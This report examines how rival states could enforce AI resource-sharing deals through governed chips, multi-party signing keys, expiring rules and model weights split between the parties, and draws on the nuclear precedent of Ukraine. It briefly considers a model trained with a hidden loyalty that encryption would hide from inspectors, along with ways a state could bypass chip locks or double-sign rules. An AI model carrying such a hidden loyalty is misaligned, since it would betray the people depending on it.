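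B would then lose less if A later broke the agreement, because B would miss out on future models but keep the ones it already has. If A had instead promised B half its income and stopped paying, B would lose every future payment. If each generation of AI is worth twice as much as the last, then three generations after A stops sharing, B's best model is worth an eighth as much as A's. A government that mainly fears ruin may tolerate that, since its old model still works as well as before, but one that cares about its strength relative to A would be alarmed.

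How much B receives also depends on how many governed chips it owns, because a model is of little use without the compute to run it. B would also be using an encrypted model throughout its economy. If A had trained the model with a hidden loyalty, the encryption that protected A's secrets would keep B's inspectors from looking for it. B might therefore insist on joint tests before accepting the model.

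Another difficulty is that if B's chips need regular firmware updates signed by A to keep working, A can withdraw the model by withholding its signature. Aarne and Petrie discuss a baseline ruleset, a minimum of computation that the chips would always allow, which could include running any model the parties had once approved. They expect this to be technically very challenging in early versions. Until it worked, B would keep its access only while A kept signing updates, unless B could get valid updates without A.

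Chips could also make sharing compulsory. A's chips might block the use of a new model until they had confirmed that B had received it. Aarne and Petrie think this would be difficult without a trusted third party to act as an escrow agent, holding what one side owes until both have met their obligations. If A only has to declare that it has delivered the model, it can send an inferior one or nothing at all. If A's chips wait for a signed receipt from B, B can take the model and withhold the receipt, which stops A from using a model it paid to build. An escrow agent could receive the encrypted model, check that it was the right one and that B's chips could run it, and then release it to both countries at once.

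Both powers would have to trust the agent as another neutral party, and the hardware was meant to remove that need. But the agent's job would be much narrower than an inspector's, and the two countries might be able to run it together. The rule would also have to cover A's own use of the model, because A could gain a decisive lead by using it for AI research without ever releasing it. Aarne and Petrie think it more likely that states would expect one another to share and would enforce this by other means. The leader might even charge a market price.

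In a simpler arrangement, B would approve A's next large training run only once A's previous model was running on B's chips. A could then withhold only one generation of model before its own progress stopped, at least on governed chips.

### Chip security in late 2026

The most developed piece of this technology checks where a chip is by timing its replies to signals from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,500 kilometres of the server. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, reports that developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and might show which country the chips are in. A rival could not use either one to learn what a chip was computing.

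American lawmakers want location checks because of smuggling. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism that could reveal whether they had been diverted to countries such as China. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond to requests for confirmation.

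The bill would require much less than a guarantee processor. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which gives the government up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose periodic audits instead of electronic checks. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that audits need to be random, or owners can hide the evidence before the auditors arrive. The bill also may not be read as requiring a kill switch or any feature that disables a chip outside a permitted area, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*. American law would therefore require chips only to report their location, not to block their use.

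Congress may soon pass the bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add it and two others to the annual defence bill, which was the last approval the sponsors needed (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). One of the other two would bar Nvidia for at least 18 months from selling China chips as powerful as its Blackwell series. Beijing had already condemned the plan in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The law could still help indirectly by creating a market for secure chips, as Petrie and colleagues hoped export controls would. But China has little reason to trust a mechanism that the US designed to keep chips away from it.

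Independent assessments of the hardware are cautious. Scher and Thiergart warned in November 2024 that existing AI chips might not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that compulsory location checks could make American chips more vulnerable. Scher and Thiergart expected most verification methods to need years of research, but thought engineers could design and test one form of hardware-enabled guarantee in under two years and then retrofit it to existing chips. Petrie and colleagues allow several years for very strong physical security and sophisticated verification. If the best time for a bargain is before anyone knows who will win, the first version might have to rely heavily on locks, seals, cameras and inspectors.

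### Old chips, new factories and better algorithms

Such a makeshift version could still be useful when A and B are near parity, because B can resume its own programme if it catches A opening enclosures or hiding a data centre. If A has a recoverable lead, the version's usefulness depends mainly on how long A would need to gather enough computing power outside the system.

It could begin with chips that manufacturers made before the agreement. Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on the makers' records, followed by inspections and, where possible, retrofits. They think a census could find most of these chips because a few companies own them, but a government could press those companies to falsify their records. Large numbers of chips already escape controls. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, cites an estimate that smugglers diverted 140,000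 advanced chips to China in 2024. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The company in the training example needed only 100,000 chips, though they were faster than most sold in 2024.

Old chips become a smaller share of the total as new ones arrive, but better algorithms let each old chip do more. If the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two thirds every year, then after three years one old chip can do what 27 could do at the start. If A had hidden one chip in twenty when it signed, those hidden chips could then train anything that all its chips together could have trained on the day it signed.

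Aarne and Petrie reply that better algorithms also help whoever has more chips, so an agreement need only govern the most advanced AI at any time and can let older abilities spread. This is a good answer if the rules let the governed chips advance, but a much weaker one if the agreement holds the most advanced AI at a fixed level, because a hidden project can then catch up and overtake it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, accepts that the case for governing AI through chips would be much weaker after large improvements in algorithms or in training across many separate sites.

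A could also manufacture new chips without guarantee processors. This would be slow now, because no country has a complete supply chain for the most advanced chips. Belfield notes that many steps in making them depend on one to three companies, whereas each kind of equipment on the international list of sensitive nuclear goods has 6 to 59 manufacturers. The parties could deliberately keep the supply chain divided, so that neither could make chips alone. An American ban on sales makes this harder by giving China a stronger reason to make everything itself. AGI would also let A manufacture the new chips sooner.

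A can also pull ahead without breaking any rules. Under a limit on the size of training runs, A can still use its permitted chips for AI research, and each better algorithm lets a run of the permitted size produce a more capable model. The parties could limit the measured abilities of models instead, but that requires tests that developers cannot cheat. They could also cap each country's total compute, though better algorithms would make that limit less effective too.

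A leader would much prefer to offer a narrower promise, for example that its AI will never undermine another country's nuclear deterrent. Aarne and Petrie warn that this is risky for the country that is behind. A treaty can list only the dangerous technologies that people foresee today, such as better missile defences. By the time the leader invents one that nobody foresaw, the other country may be too weak to demand a new treaty.

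Once A has a decisive lead, chips that only report violations are useless to B. Chips that block violations would keep doing so however weak B became, but they are in A's buildings. A could send the inspectors home and spend as long as it liked trying to break into the chips' enclosures, or it could make new chips in factories closed to outsiders. Neither method would let A take back a model already running on B's chips, provided those chips no longer needed A's signature. To take it back, A would have to seize or destroy B's data centres. A would be strong enough to do that, but it would have to attack B, whereas it could end an ordinary sharing agreement if it just stopped paying.

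## Authorisation that needs several parties' keys

If country A could change the rules on its governed chips by itself, it could drop the limits as soon as it was ahead. The parties can prevent this with a k-of-n rule, under which a change needs signatures from at least *k* of *n* key holders. The mathematics is simple and old, but choosing *k* is harder, and so is enforcing the signature requirement on a country that has the chips in its own buildings.

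### Dividing a secret

Shamir (1979) showed how to divide a secret number into *n* shares so that any *k* of them reveal it, while *k* − 1 reveal nothing about it. The method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and so on. The LibreTexts textbook chapter *Shamir Secret Sharing* gives the general procedure.

Suppose any three of five holders should be able to recover the secret number 5. All arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by the prime number 17, so 23 counts as 6.

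1. A dealer picks a parabola that equals the secret at *x* = 0 and is otherwise random, such as *f*(*x*) = 5 + 3*x* + *x*<sup>2</sup>.
2. Each holder receives one point on it. The five shares, from *f*(1) to *f*(5), are 9, 15, 6, 16 and 11.
3. Any three holders can work out which parabola passes through their points and find its value at zero. For the first three holders, the calculation is 3 × 9 − 3 × 15 + 6 = −12, and adding 17 gives 5.

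If only the first two holders cooperate, they can work out that the secret is one less than the third holder's share. But that share, and therefore the secret, could be any number from 0 to 16. A country with far better computers would learn no more, because the two shares don't determine the secret. Digital signatures are less safe in this respect, since they depend on mathematical problems that nobody yet knows how to solve quickly.

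Secret sharing suits a key that the parties expect to use once. After three holders combine their shares, anyone who sees the key can use it alone, and the dealer who split it knew it from the start. For permission that the parties will grant repeatedly, it is simpler to give each holder its own signing key and have the chip count the valid signatures. Cryptographic methods also let several holders produce one joint signature without ever assembling the whole key.

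### Who can approve and who can block

A group can block a change if the holders outside the group are too few to approve it. With *n* holders, that takes *n* − *k* + 1 of them:

| Signatures needed | Smallest group that can approve | Smallest group that can block |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

Aarne and Petrie give the number of key holders needed to block approval as *n* − *k*, which is one too few. Under a 4-of-5 rule, a single objector leaves four holders who can still approve.

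The mistake would matter in a system where states had different numbers of votes, which Aarne and Petrie also consider. If a change needed 67 votes out of 100, a state with 33 might wrongly believe it had a veto, when the other states held the 67 needed. They could then slow down the type of chip that state mainly used, or force it to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason, but add that states might accept being outvoted if they were uncertain enough about which of them it would happen to. Rivals near parity are in roughly that position, so a voting rule that could compel the eventual leader to share would be easiest to agree on early.

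In each row of the table, the two group sizes add up to six. Any rule that makes the bargain harder to change therefore makes it easier to obstruct, and the obstruction is sometimes accidental. Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* describes such an accident at the International Association for Cryptologic Research in 2025. Three trustees each held part of the key to an online election, and counting the votes required all three parts. One trustee lost his part, so the association had to void the election. NDTV reported that the association would require only two of the three parts in future.

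If each of five holders had an independent 2 per cent chance of losing its key in a given year, a system that needed all five keys would fail in about one year in ten, and one that needed any four would fail in about one year in 260. States would presumably keep backups, but each backup would give rivals another copy to steal.

### Rules that expire

In Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme for AI chips, a small group of major states or blocs act as approvers. Smaller states could share one approver's place. Manufacturers build the approvers' public keys into each guarantee processor. Every change to the rules needs all the approvers' signatures, so a majority cannot rewrite the agreement to suit itself. The drawback is that safety rules can be only as strict as the least cautious approver will accept.

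Governed chips need regular updates to keep running because each version of the rules has an expiry date. The first versions might last only a month so that the parties could correct faults quickly, and later versions might last longer.

Expiry makes a veto much more powerful. An approver that refuses to sign would otherwise only keep the current rules in place, but with expiry its refusal stops every governed chip in the world when the current version runs out. One approver could use this threat to demand a larger share of the resources. Worse, an approver that had secretly freed its own chips could refuse to sign and disable everyone else's.

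Aarne and Petrie therefore let a smaller number of approvers extend the current version. If one signature is enough for an extension, the chips would stop only if all five approvers refused. But this also lets one approver cheat. Suppose all five discover a new danger and sign stricter rules on 1 March. Approver A then secretly signs an extension of the February rules and uses it in one of its data centres. The chips there cannot detect that a newer version exists, so they keep running under the old rules.

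Requiring more signatures for an extension makes it harder for approvers to secretly keep the old rules in force, but easier for them to shut everything down. If an extension needs *e* of the five signatures, *e* approvers can do the first and 6 − *e* can do the second. Requiring three signatures is the best balance with five approvers, because either one then takes three approvers working together. With only three blocs, a majority is two, and any two could hold the third one's chips hostage.

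Aarne and Petrie suggest two further protections against double signing:

- **Attestation.** Chips could prove to the other parties which version they are running, though A could still claim that those in its secret data centre had been lost in transit.
- **Numbered signatures.** Each approver could keep its signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign two versions for the same period. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research. Since A would have its own signing device in its possession, this protection would be only as good as the device's tamper-proof enclosure.

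The parties could also have an expired chip fall back on the baseline ruleset instead of locking. That ruleset might let the chip run approved models but not do AI research, so a dispute between governments would stop new research without shutting down hospitals. A veto would also be less frightening to a leader that already had the models it wanted.

Another option is a ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive. It works by making updates optional, so chip owners install only those that give them more freedom. No coalition could impose harsher terms later, but the parties also couldn't make anyone fix a security flaw.

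### A licence as leverage

Aarne and Petrie also describe a simpler mutual veto. Most of each state's chips would need a licence signed by the other state, so either could disable much of the other's computing power by letting the licences lapse. They don't expect this to happen regularly, but the veto is meant to let a lagging state threaten it to make the leader slow down or share its technology.

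The same threat could enforce payment. Suppose A earns $100 billion a year from AGI, owes B half, and depends on licensed chips for 90 per cent of the income. If A stops paying and B withholds the licence, A is left with $10 billion a year instead of $50 billion, so it does better by paying. With licences that last three months, A could keep about one quarterly payment of $12.5 billion before its chips stopped.

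This works only while the share of A's income that comes from licensed chips is larger than the share A owes B. Once A earned more than half its income from unlicensed chips, losing the licence would cost it less than paying B. A could reach that point by building new data centres faster than the old ones wore out, without tampering with any locks.

A party that can use a veto to enforce a debt can also use it to extort more than it is owed. In the example, A would rather pay anything up to $90 billion than lose its licensed chips, so B might demand $80 billion instead of the agreed $50 billion. However, B's threat to withhold the licence is less believable when B is demanding extra than when it is enforcing the debt. If A has already stopped paying, B loses no payments by withholding the licence, but if A is still paying the agreed $50 billion, B would have to give that up. A could retaliate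 against B's chips in both cases, but this would do B little harm if B was far behind and earned little from them.

The parties could guard against extortion by letting A's chips run on a licence signed by any one of several states. Disabling the chips would then require all of those states to refuse to sign. But B could no longer enforce its share alone, and A could safely stop handing over that share if just one of the states kept signing.

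### Locks on nuclear weapons

This kind of control has been tried with nuclear weapons. From the late 1950s, British crews operated American Thor missiles under a dual-key system, in effect a 2-of-2 rule. A British officer's key started the launch and an American officer's key armed the warhead, so a nuclear strike needed both countries' consent.

A permissive action link does a similar job by locking a weapon until someone enters the right code. Blair (1992), in *Break-Up of the U.S.S.R.*, explains that the lock is often part of the warhead, while similar devices on bombers and missiles prevent the crew from releasing or launching the weapon. In the Soviet Union, the general staff held the codes for strategic weapons and would send them to the crews only on orders from the top leadership.

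Blair, a former American missile launch officer, thought Soviet safeguards were stricter than those of any other nuclear power. But he warned that the engineers had designed them to resist being bypassed for a limited period, and that "virtually any safeguard can be bypassed" given enough time.

### Ukraine's warheads and Moscow's codes

The break-up of the Soviet Union in December 1991 left more than 4,500 nuclear weapons in Ukraine, the third-largest arsenal in the world. *The Disintegration of the USSR and the Fate of the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025) discusses what happened to them. Russia had removed the smaller, tactical weapons by May 1992. About 1,900 strategic warheads, 176 long-range missiles and 44 bombers remained in Ukraine, but the launch codes were in Moscow.

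Formally, the four states that had inherited Soviet nuclear weapons shared control of them. The leaders of Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan were to decide jointly on any launch, over a special telephone line. Sinovets and Budjeryn (2017), in *Interpreting the Bomb*, report an allegation that the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, signed a secret decree that let him skip this step in an emergency. The equipment would not have stopped him, because it did not check for the other three leaders' consent.

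Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, tried to get a veto that did not depend on trusting Moscow. He wanted a "blocking button", but a leading Ukrainian missile engineer said Ukraine could not add one without Russia's cooperation. According to Blair, Kravchuk gained the ability to cut the link through which launch orders normally passed, though Moscow could send them another way. A later procedure relied on one general to consult Kravchuk before obeying an order from Moscow. Ukrainian officials told American diplomats that no missile in Ukraine would fly without Kravchuk's order, but the evidence that anything physically prevented such a launch is weak.

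It is also uncertain how long Moscow's own locks would have held. Sinovets and Budjeryn cite estimates that Ukraine could have gained launch control in 6 to 18 months. Time magazine reported a Russian calculation that breaking the codes would take six months to a year. Nobody tested either estimate, and Russia had reasons to exaggerate the danger. Sinovets and Budjeryn found that Ukraine's general staff never received orders to plan a takeover.

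Ukraine's own engineers understood the equipment, an advantage that a leading AI power would share. A Ukrainian company had built some of the devices that blocked unauthorised launches. Budjeryn argues in War on the Rocks that such knowledge was a more important asset than the weapons themselves.

Even with control of the launch codes, Ukraine would not have had a lasting arsenal. Its most modern missiles could not hit anything closer than 2,700 kilometres, so they were useless against European Russia. The warheads would have reached the end of their service life within five to ten years. Ukraine's space agency estimated that it would cost $3 billion to develop a guidance system and build plants for enriching uranium and making warheads.

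Each country also depended on the other for maintenance. Russia serviced the warheads in Ukraine, while Ukrainian factories serviced some of the missiles in Russia. This resembled a mutual licence veto. In her commentary in the discussion by Pifer and colleagues, Polina Sinovets writes that Russia ended its dependence by using the START II treaty to shift away from the multiple-warhead missiles that Ukraine specialised in.

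### How Moscow used the time

Moscow did more than rely on the locks. It first took back the tactical weapons, which Sinovets thinks probably had no permissive action links. When Ukraine suspended these transfers in early 1992, Russian officials threatened that the weapons "may be destroyed at their current locations". The Federation of American Scientists records a further warning that Russia would treat any interference with its command system as a direct military threat. According to a chronology published by the National Security Archive, a Russian official told the American embassy in May 1993 that Russia had removed the flight codes from all the air-launched cruise missiles at Ukrainian bases.

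Russia and the United States also negotiated with Ukraine, which agreed in January 1994 to send the remaining warheads to Russia. In return, it was to get reactor fuel equal in value to the uranium in them, American money for dismantling missiles and bombers, and assurances about its security. The last warheads left in June 1996.

That was four and a half years after the Soviet Union broke up, three times the longest estimate of how long Ukraine would have needed to override the locks, so the locks alone cannot explain why Ukraine gave up the weapons. Ukraine was in a deep economic crisis, relied on Russia for nuclear fuel, and expected sanctions and isolation if it kept them. Many of its leaders had also wanted to get rid of the weapons from the start.

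The security assurances went into the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. As the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine Review* points out, the memorandum provided no remedy for a breach beyond an appeal to the UN Security Council, where every signatory except Ukraine had a veto. The most likely violator could therefore block the only remedy. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

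Robin Möser, another contributor to the discussion, calls the assurances "hollow". Steven Pifer, who helped negotiate the deal for the United States, rejects the view that Ukraine should have kept the weapons. He argues that it could not have sustained a deterrent at the time, and that giving them up brought it aid and much better relations with the West. Both can be right, because Ukraine had leverage over only some of the promises it received. It could have stopped sending warheads if the fuel had not arrived, but it had nothing left to withhold by the time Russia broke its promise about borders.

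### What a lock would have to buy time for

Locks would be less effective under a resource-sharing agreement than the Ukrainian case suggests. Moscow held the codes and was also the stronger party, so it could threaten force if anyone tampered with the weapons. If A takes the lead in AI, the weaker country, B, will hold the key to A's chips. B can withhold permission to use them, but A will have physical control of the chips and can have its best engineers try to bypass the lock.

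While they worked, B would have to notice the attempt, free its own chips from the agreed limits and restart its AI programme. It might also persuade other countries to stop supplying A with chipmaking equipment. To take the chips away or destroy them, as Moscow did with some of its weapons and codes, B would need access to A's data centres, which A could refuse.

Suppose A needs twelve months to break the locks and B discovers the attempt after three. B then has nine months to respond, more than the 6.9 months that the leader needs in Gan's example. But if AI makes A's engineers ten times as fast, breaking the locks takes about five weeks, and A finishes almost two months before B finds out. Better locks would help, but less and less as A's AI improved.

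When A and B are near parity, or B could still catch up, the locks are useful if they hold until B has responded. Once A has a decisive lead, no response by B would change the result. B would therefore have to use its veto earlier, while A still depended on licensed chips, and refuse each new licence until A had handed over something it could not easily take back, such as power stations built in B's territory.

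A secret split by Shamir's method is safer than one locked in a chip. An engineer with enough time can break into the chip, but two of the five holders can never work out the secret from their shares alone, because the missing part is held elsewhere. To get the same protection for an AI model, the parties would have to divide the model itself among them.

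## Model weights split among the parties

Countries A and B could split an AI model's weights so that neither can run or retrain the model without the other. B would not have to lock A's chips, because A would never hold the whole model. If A stopped sharing the model's income, B could refuse to take part in further runs or delete its own portion of the weights. Researchers call this aim shared model governance, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists it among the field's unsolved problems.

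### Four ways to own a model jointly

A language model passes its input through dozens of layers, each with its own weights. The simplest method is to give A some of the layers and B the rest. Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting*, describe one step of training when Alice holds the first layer and Bob holds the others:

1. Alice runs the data through her layer and sends Bob the resulting numbers, called activations.
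2. Bob runs these through his layers, compares the model's answer with the correct one, and works out how to adjust his weights.
3. Bob sends Alice gradients, numbers that show how her layer's output should have differed.
4. Alice uses the gradients to adjust her own weights.

Running the finished model takes only the forward half of this process. Each party sees its own weights and whatever crosses the boundary, which can reveal private data. *Split Happens* (Khan, Budzys and Michalas, 2025) lists several attacks that reconstruct a party's data from activations or gradients. Splitting the model adds almost no computation, but distance slows the model down. A model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and every token has to pass through all the layers. A signal in optical fibre takes about 0.11 seconds to travel from Washington to Beijing and back, so a model split between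 the two cities could produce at most nine tokens a second in any one conversation, though it could hold many conversations at once.

Secure multi-party computation divides every weight instead. Suppose one weight is 12 and all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 17, as in the example of Shamir's method. A holds 5 and B holds 7, which are random except that they add up to 12. To multiply the weight by 3, A calculates 15 and B calculates 21, which becomes 4. Their results add up to 19, which becomes 2. This is correct because 3 × 12 = 36, which also becomes 2. Neither party has learned the weight. The parties have to exchange messages for each multiplication if the input is secret too, and for the steps between layers that are not simple multiplication.

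Each party sees only random-looking numbers and the outputs meant for it. As with Shamir's shares, the protection holds no matter how much computing power anyone has, as long as the shareholders don't collude. Some fast systems use three servers, any two of which could rebuild the weights, so A would need to win over only one other party.

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. *SECO* (Chen and Khisti, 2024) explains a version for several parties. Each party generates a secret key and a matching public key. The parties combine their public keys into one, which they could use to encrypt the model's weights. A single computer can then run the model with little further communication. The answer is also encrypted. Each party partially decrypts it with its own secret key, and the parties can read it only by combining all the partial decryptions.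 They have to trust that nobody can solve the mathematical problem behind the encryption. Each party must also check that it is helping to decrypt an answer and not the weights, since the same procedure would decrypt either.

Secure hardware keeps the whole model inside a chip whose memory the machine's owner cannot read. The chip could be designed to run the model only if both countries had signed. Neither would see the weights or need to exchange much data, but both would have to trust the chip's maker and its physical defences. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) describes such hardware as meant to reduce the trust users must place in whoever hosts the machine. If A hosts the machine and has months to break in, the model is no safer than any other secret stored in A's chips.

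### What the protection costs

In 2018, Martic and colleagues estimated the computational overhead at more than 1,000-fold for homomorphic encryption and more than 24-fold for multi-party computation. They ruled out both methods for training large neural networks.

Running a model under encryption has since become possible, but it is still very slow. In September, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) reported that Themis, their system for running a small open model on encrypted text, took 366 seconds to process 128 tokens on one H100 chip. By November, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had reported times of 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight for a similar task. Without encryption, one H100 can do the roughly two trillion operations required in a few hundredths of a second, so encryption still makes a single chip thousands of times slower.

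These figures also understate the computation needed for a jointly owned model. In the system that Fan and colleagues built, the user's question is encrypted but the server holds the weights unencrypted. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) notes that designers can encrypt the weights instead. But then everything after the first layer is encrypted as well, so the computer has to multiply pairs of encrypted numbers. According to *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026), this takes substantially more computation.

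For multi-party computation, *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites a speed of about five minutes per token for LLaMA-7B, a small model from 2023. At that speed, a 1,000-token answer would take three and a half days. The paper also cites traffic of 60 and 285 gigabytes for two other systems. These comparisons may have been chosen to be unflattering, because the paper proposes a different method, based on secure hardware. Newer designs are faster. *FuseFSS* (2026), which uses two servers with recent Nvidia chips, cut the running time of the language model BERT-large by a quarter compared with the best earlier system of its kind. Its estimate for a long-distance network assumes a delay of 4 milliseconds, but the one-way delay between Washington and Beijing is more than ten times as long, so the two countries would probably want to put their servers side by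 side.

Secure hardware slows a model down far less. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a loss of 1 to 3 per cent of a B200 chip's output when the software was set up well, and 30 to 40 per cent with standard settings. They work for Confidential.ai, a vendor, but academic researchers Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a similar loss of 4 to 8 per cent on the older H100.

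Training under encryption is much further behind. In *CRYPTGPU*, Tan, Knott and colleagues (2021) divided AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model that is tiny by current standards, among three servers. They cut the estimated time to train it on a small set of images from over a year to just over a week. In 2025, Khan and colleagues still considered full training impractical under function secret sharing, one of the more efficient forms of multi-party computation.

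Many of these systems also assume that every participant follows the procedure and merely tries to learn what it can in the process. A government that had decided to break the agreement might not follow the procedure. For now, two countries that want to train a leading model together would have to choose between using secure hardware and dividing the model's layers between them.

### How hard a missing part is to replace

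Dividing the layers takes little extra computation, but it has no mathematical guarantee. Martic and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind, therefore measured how much training it takes to replace a missing part. They assumed that the attacker had everything except the missing weights, including all the training data or a simulator of the model's environment. They trained a model, reset one part to random values, and trained it again until it performed as well as before. They retrained in several ways, such as adjusting the whole model or only the missing part.

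Let *C*(α) be the number of training steps that the original model needed to make a fraction α of its total improvement, and *C*′(α) the number that the damaged model needs to get back to the same level. The hardness of completing the model is

hardness(α) = the lowest expected value of *C*′(α)/*C*(α) for any method of retraining

A hardness of 0 means the missing part offers no protection, and 1 means recovering the model is no easier than training one from scratch. The table gives the median hardness of full recovery (α = 1) with the best method tried. The ranges cover the different parts that Martic and colleagues reset.

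| Model | Task | Cost of recovery, as a share of original training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | Recognising ImageNet photographs | 39–44% |
| ResNet50 | Recognising ImageNet photographs | 34–36% |
| A3C | Playing Atari games | 11–66% |
| Rainbow, without its saved experience | Playing Atari games | 70–71% |
| Rainbow, with its saved experience | Playing Atari games | 39–52% |
| IMPALA | Tasks in DeepMind Lab, a 3D simulator | 39–51% |

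The type and location of the missing part mattered more than its size. A3C's first layer has 8,192 weights, and replacing it took 66 per cent of the original training. Replacing a later layer with 144 times as many weights took only 33 per cent. Martic and colleagues also built a small and a large AlexNet, with about 7 million and 55 million weights, and found no significant difference in how hard the missing parts were to replace. B should therefore ask for the layers that are hardest to replace, not for half of the weights.

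Rainbow's results suggest that the parties should also divide the training records. A game-playing model learns from its own attempts, and a damaged model plays too badly to produce useful ones. An attacker with a record of the intact model's play could skip much of the work of generating useful attempts.

Martic and colleagues describe their figures as upper limits, because they tried only a few ways of retraining and faster ones probably exist. Some of the figures may also reflect the set-up. For example, every layer of AlexNet had a hardness of exactly 0.5 at 90 per cent recovery, but the retraining schedule reached its first two stages twice as fast as the original. ResNet50 regained 90 per cent of its improvement with only 2 to 15 per cent of the training it had originally needed to reach that level. However, none of the experiments used a large language model, and they reset only one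 part at a time. B could hold many layers, which might be harder to replace.

A would also have information that the attacker in these experiments did not use. Every time the two countries ran the model, A could record the inputs and outputs of B's layers, then train new layers to imitate them. A could also train a new model to imitate the whole model's answers, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the abilities of the language model BERT using 3 per cent of the training compute. DistilBERT's makers had full access to BERT, so A might find imitation harder, but encryption does not prevent it, because the owners need to read the model's answers to use it.

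### Training a model that nobody can assemble

The closest thing to a practical scheme for joint training comes from Pluralis Research, a company that wants volunteers to train large models together and share the revenue. Each volunteer would hold a block of layers. A thief could collect every block by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under new names. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage et al., 2026) describes how to prevent this by changing the blocks so often that copies from different times do not work together.

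Suppose one block multiplies its input by 6 and the next multiplies the result by 5, so together they multiply by 30. The system picks a random number, say 2, multiplies the first block by it and divides the second block by it. The blocks become 12 and 2.5, which still give 30. Next time it picks 4, and the blocks become 48 and 0.625. A thief who copied the first block before this change and the second block after it gets 12 × 0.625 = 7.5 instead of 30, so the stolen pair is useless. The real system does the same with large random matrices, and the participants discard each matrix after using it.

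Long and colleagues tested the method on language models with up to about a billion weights. After 10,000 changes, the models worked as well as before. Making a change every 30 seconds added about 3 per cent to the running time and 10 per cent to the memory needed. In training, the method added 1.6 per cent to the time. Stitching together mismatched blocks and retraining the result took at least 60 per cent of the compute needed to train a model from scratch. That falls short of the standard in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024), under which no group should be able to extract a model with less compute than training it from scratch would take.

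The design suits a large group of volunteers better than two rival states, because it assumes that most participants are honest and that no attacker controls more than a small fraction of the machines. With two states, A would permanently hold about half the model, and its blocks would always fit one another, so it would face the easier problem that Martic and colleagues studied. The changes could still protect B against spies, who would have to copy all of B's blocks at almost the same moment. Long and colleagues simulated the method only on single machines, so nobody knows how it performs between real data centres.

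They also warn that nobody can inspect or disable the weights of a model split this way. B therefore could not check it for a hidden loyalty, just as B could not check an encrypted model on governed chips.

### How quickly a shared model ages

A withheld share loses value even if nobody attacks it, because the same progress that makes hidden chips more useful also makes an equal model cheaper to train. If the cost falls by a factor of *r* each year, a model that cost *C* to train will cost *C*/*r*<sup>*t*</sup> to match after *t* years. For example, if the shared model cost $900 million and *r* is 3, A can train an equally able model without B's share for $300 million after one year and $100 million after two.

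A threefold fall is now towards the low end of the estimates. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of two to six from a 2024 study. In February 2026 Anson Ho, who wrote *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gave a personal best guess of about ten, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also estimates about ten, by a method that it calls "quite unreliable". MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates about 60 for reaching a level of ability that another model has already reached, as A would be trying to do.

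| Yearly fall in cost | Cost to match a $900 million model after one year | After two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2-fold | $450 million | $225 million |
| 3-fold | $300 million | $100 million |
| 10-fold | $90 million | $9 million |
| 50-fold | $18 million | $360,000 |

By Ho's best guess, then, the share protects a hundredth of the original cost after two years, rather than a ninth. A small developer's costs might fall less. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that much of the measured progress comes from a few innovations that save more compute in larger training runs. That would not help B much, because a country leading in AI could afford large runs.

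The model becomes outdated even faster relative to what A can afford. *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth in compute for the largest training runs at about fivefold a year. If that continues while costs fall tenfold, a model that required the world's largest training run will require a fiftieth of the next year's largest run.

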